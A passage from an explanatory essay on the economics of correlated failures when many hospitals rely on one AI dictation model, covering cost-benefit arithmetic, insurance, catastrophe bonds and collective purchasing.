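Here *E* is the expected value, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation. With a 2% chance of losing $5 billion, σ is $700 million. If λ is 0.1, the standard breaks even when it cuts the chance of that loss by about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.4. The simple calculation may therefore be too strict, but this can't settle an argument about costs because the value of λ is a choice.

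The simple calculation also leaves out some benefits. A standard that makes the model drop fewer doses helps patients every week, even if the hospitals never all fail together. But the $20 million has to include what everyone spends. If the standard made 500 firms maintain quality management systems at €71,400 a year each, those systems alone would cost €35.7 million a year.

The provider itself has much less to gain from the standard. If its contracts make it responsible for only a tenth of the damage, preventing the failure saves it $500 million, so the standard has to lower the chance of failure by 4 percentage points to pay for itself. If that chance is only 2% to begin with, even a perfect standard would lose the provider money. The hospitals and their patients bear the other nine tenths of the damage but don't decide how carefully the provider tests its updates. This is the economic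 argument for making the standard compulsory, or for making the provider pay for more of the damage. A standard may still not be the best use of the money, because a fallback might achieve the same reduction for less.

The cost of these measures is at best roughly known, and nobody has good figures for how likely a joint failure is, how much a standard would reduce that likelihood, or how much damage the failure would do.

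### Can insurers or buyers supply the missing numbers?

Insurers price uncertain losses, and their prices can change how people behave. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, where rising premiums led owners to put on new roofs to get better terms. An insurer could similarly charge less to a hospital that tests its model after updates and keeps trained typists.

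Shared models make this kind of insurance difficult. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals for $1 million each, and each hospital has a 2% chance of making a claim in a given year. Claims average $2 million a year, so the insurer might charge the group $2.5 million a year. If the hospitals use unrelated models, a year with ten claims is very rare. If they all use the same model, the insurer pays nothing in most years, but in one year out of 50 it pays $100 million, or 40 years of premiums. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, limit what it pays or exclude failures of the shared model from coverage. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also say that shared models make the risk harder to estimate.

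They suggest spreading it through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors earn high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. Some of these bonds pay out when a measurement crosses a set threshold, which is quick but can miss real losses. For example, a bond that paid only when a model was completely unavailable for eight hours would have paid nothing for OpenAI's fifteen-hour outage in June 2025, because at most 35% of requests failed at any time.

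An insurer can't calculate the chance of an event that has hardly ever happened. But before selling a policy, it can ask every customer which AI models they use and what their fallback is. An insurer with 10,000 customers would then know how many depend on each model, a number almost nobody outside finance can count today. A regulator could require insurers to share those totals without naming the customers.

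The twelve hospitals could also buy their dictation product together and demand notice before each model update, the provider's test results and compensation for outages. Large customers do have influence. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that some AI companies, to keep up their sales, have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without a cap. A small hospital buying alone is unlikely to get such terms. The terms also amount to expensive insurance if they raise the contract's price by more than the hospital's expected losses.

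The buyers could help most by estimating the damage an outage would do. The provider doesn't know how a day without dictation would affect a hospital, and the hospital may not know either until it happens. The twelve hospitals could find out by switching the product off on a planned day and recording the extra hours worked, the delayed discharges and the mistakes. They would also learn whether their typists can handle the extra work.
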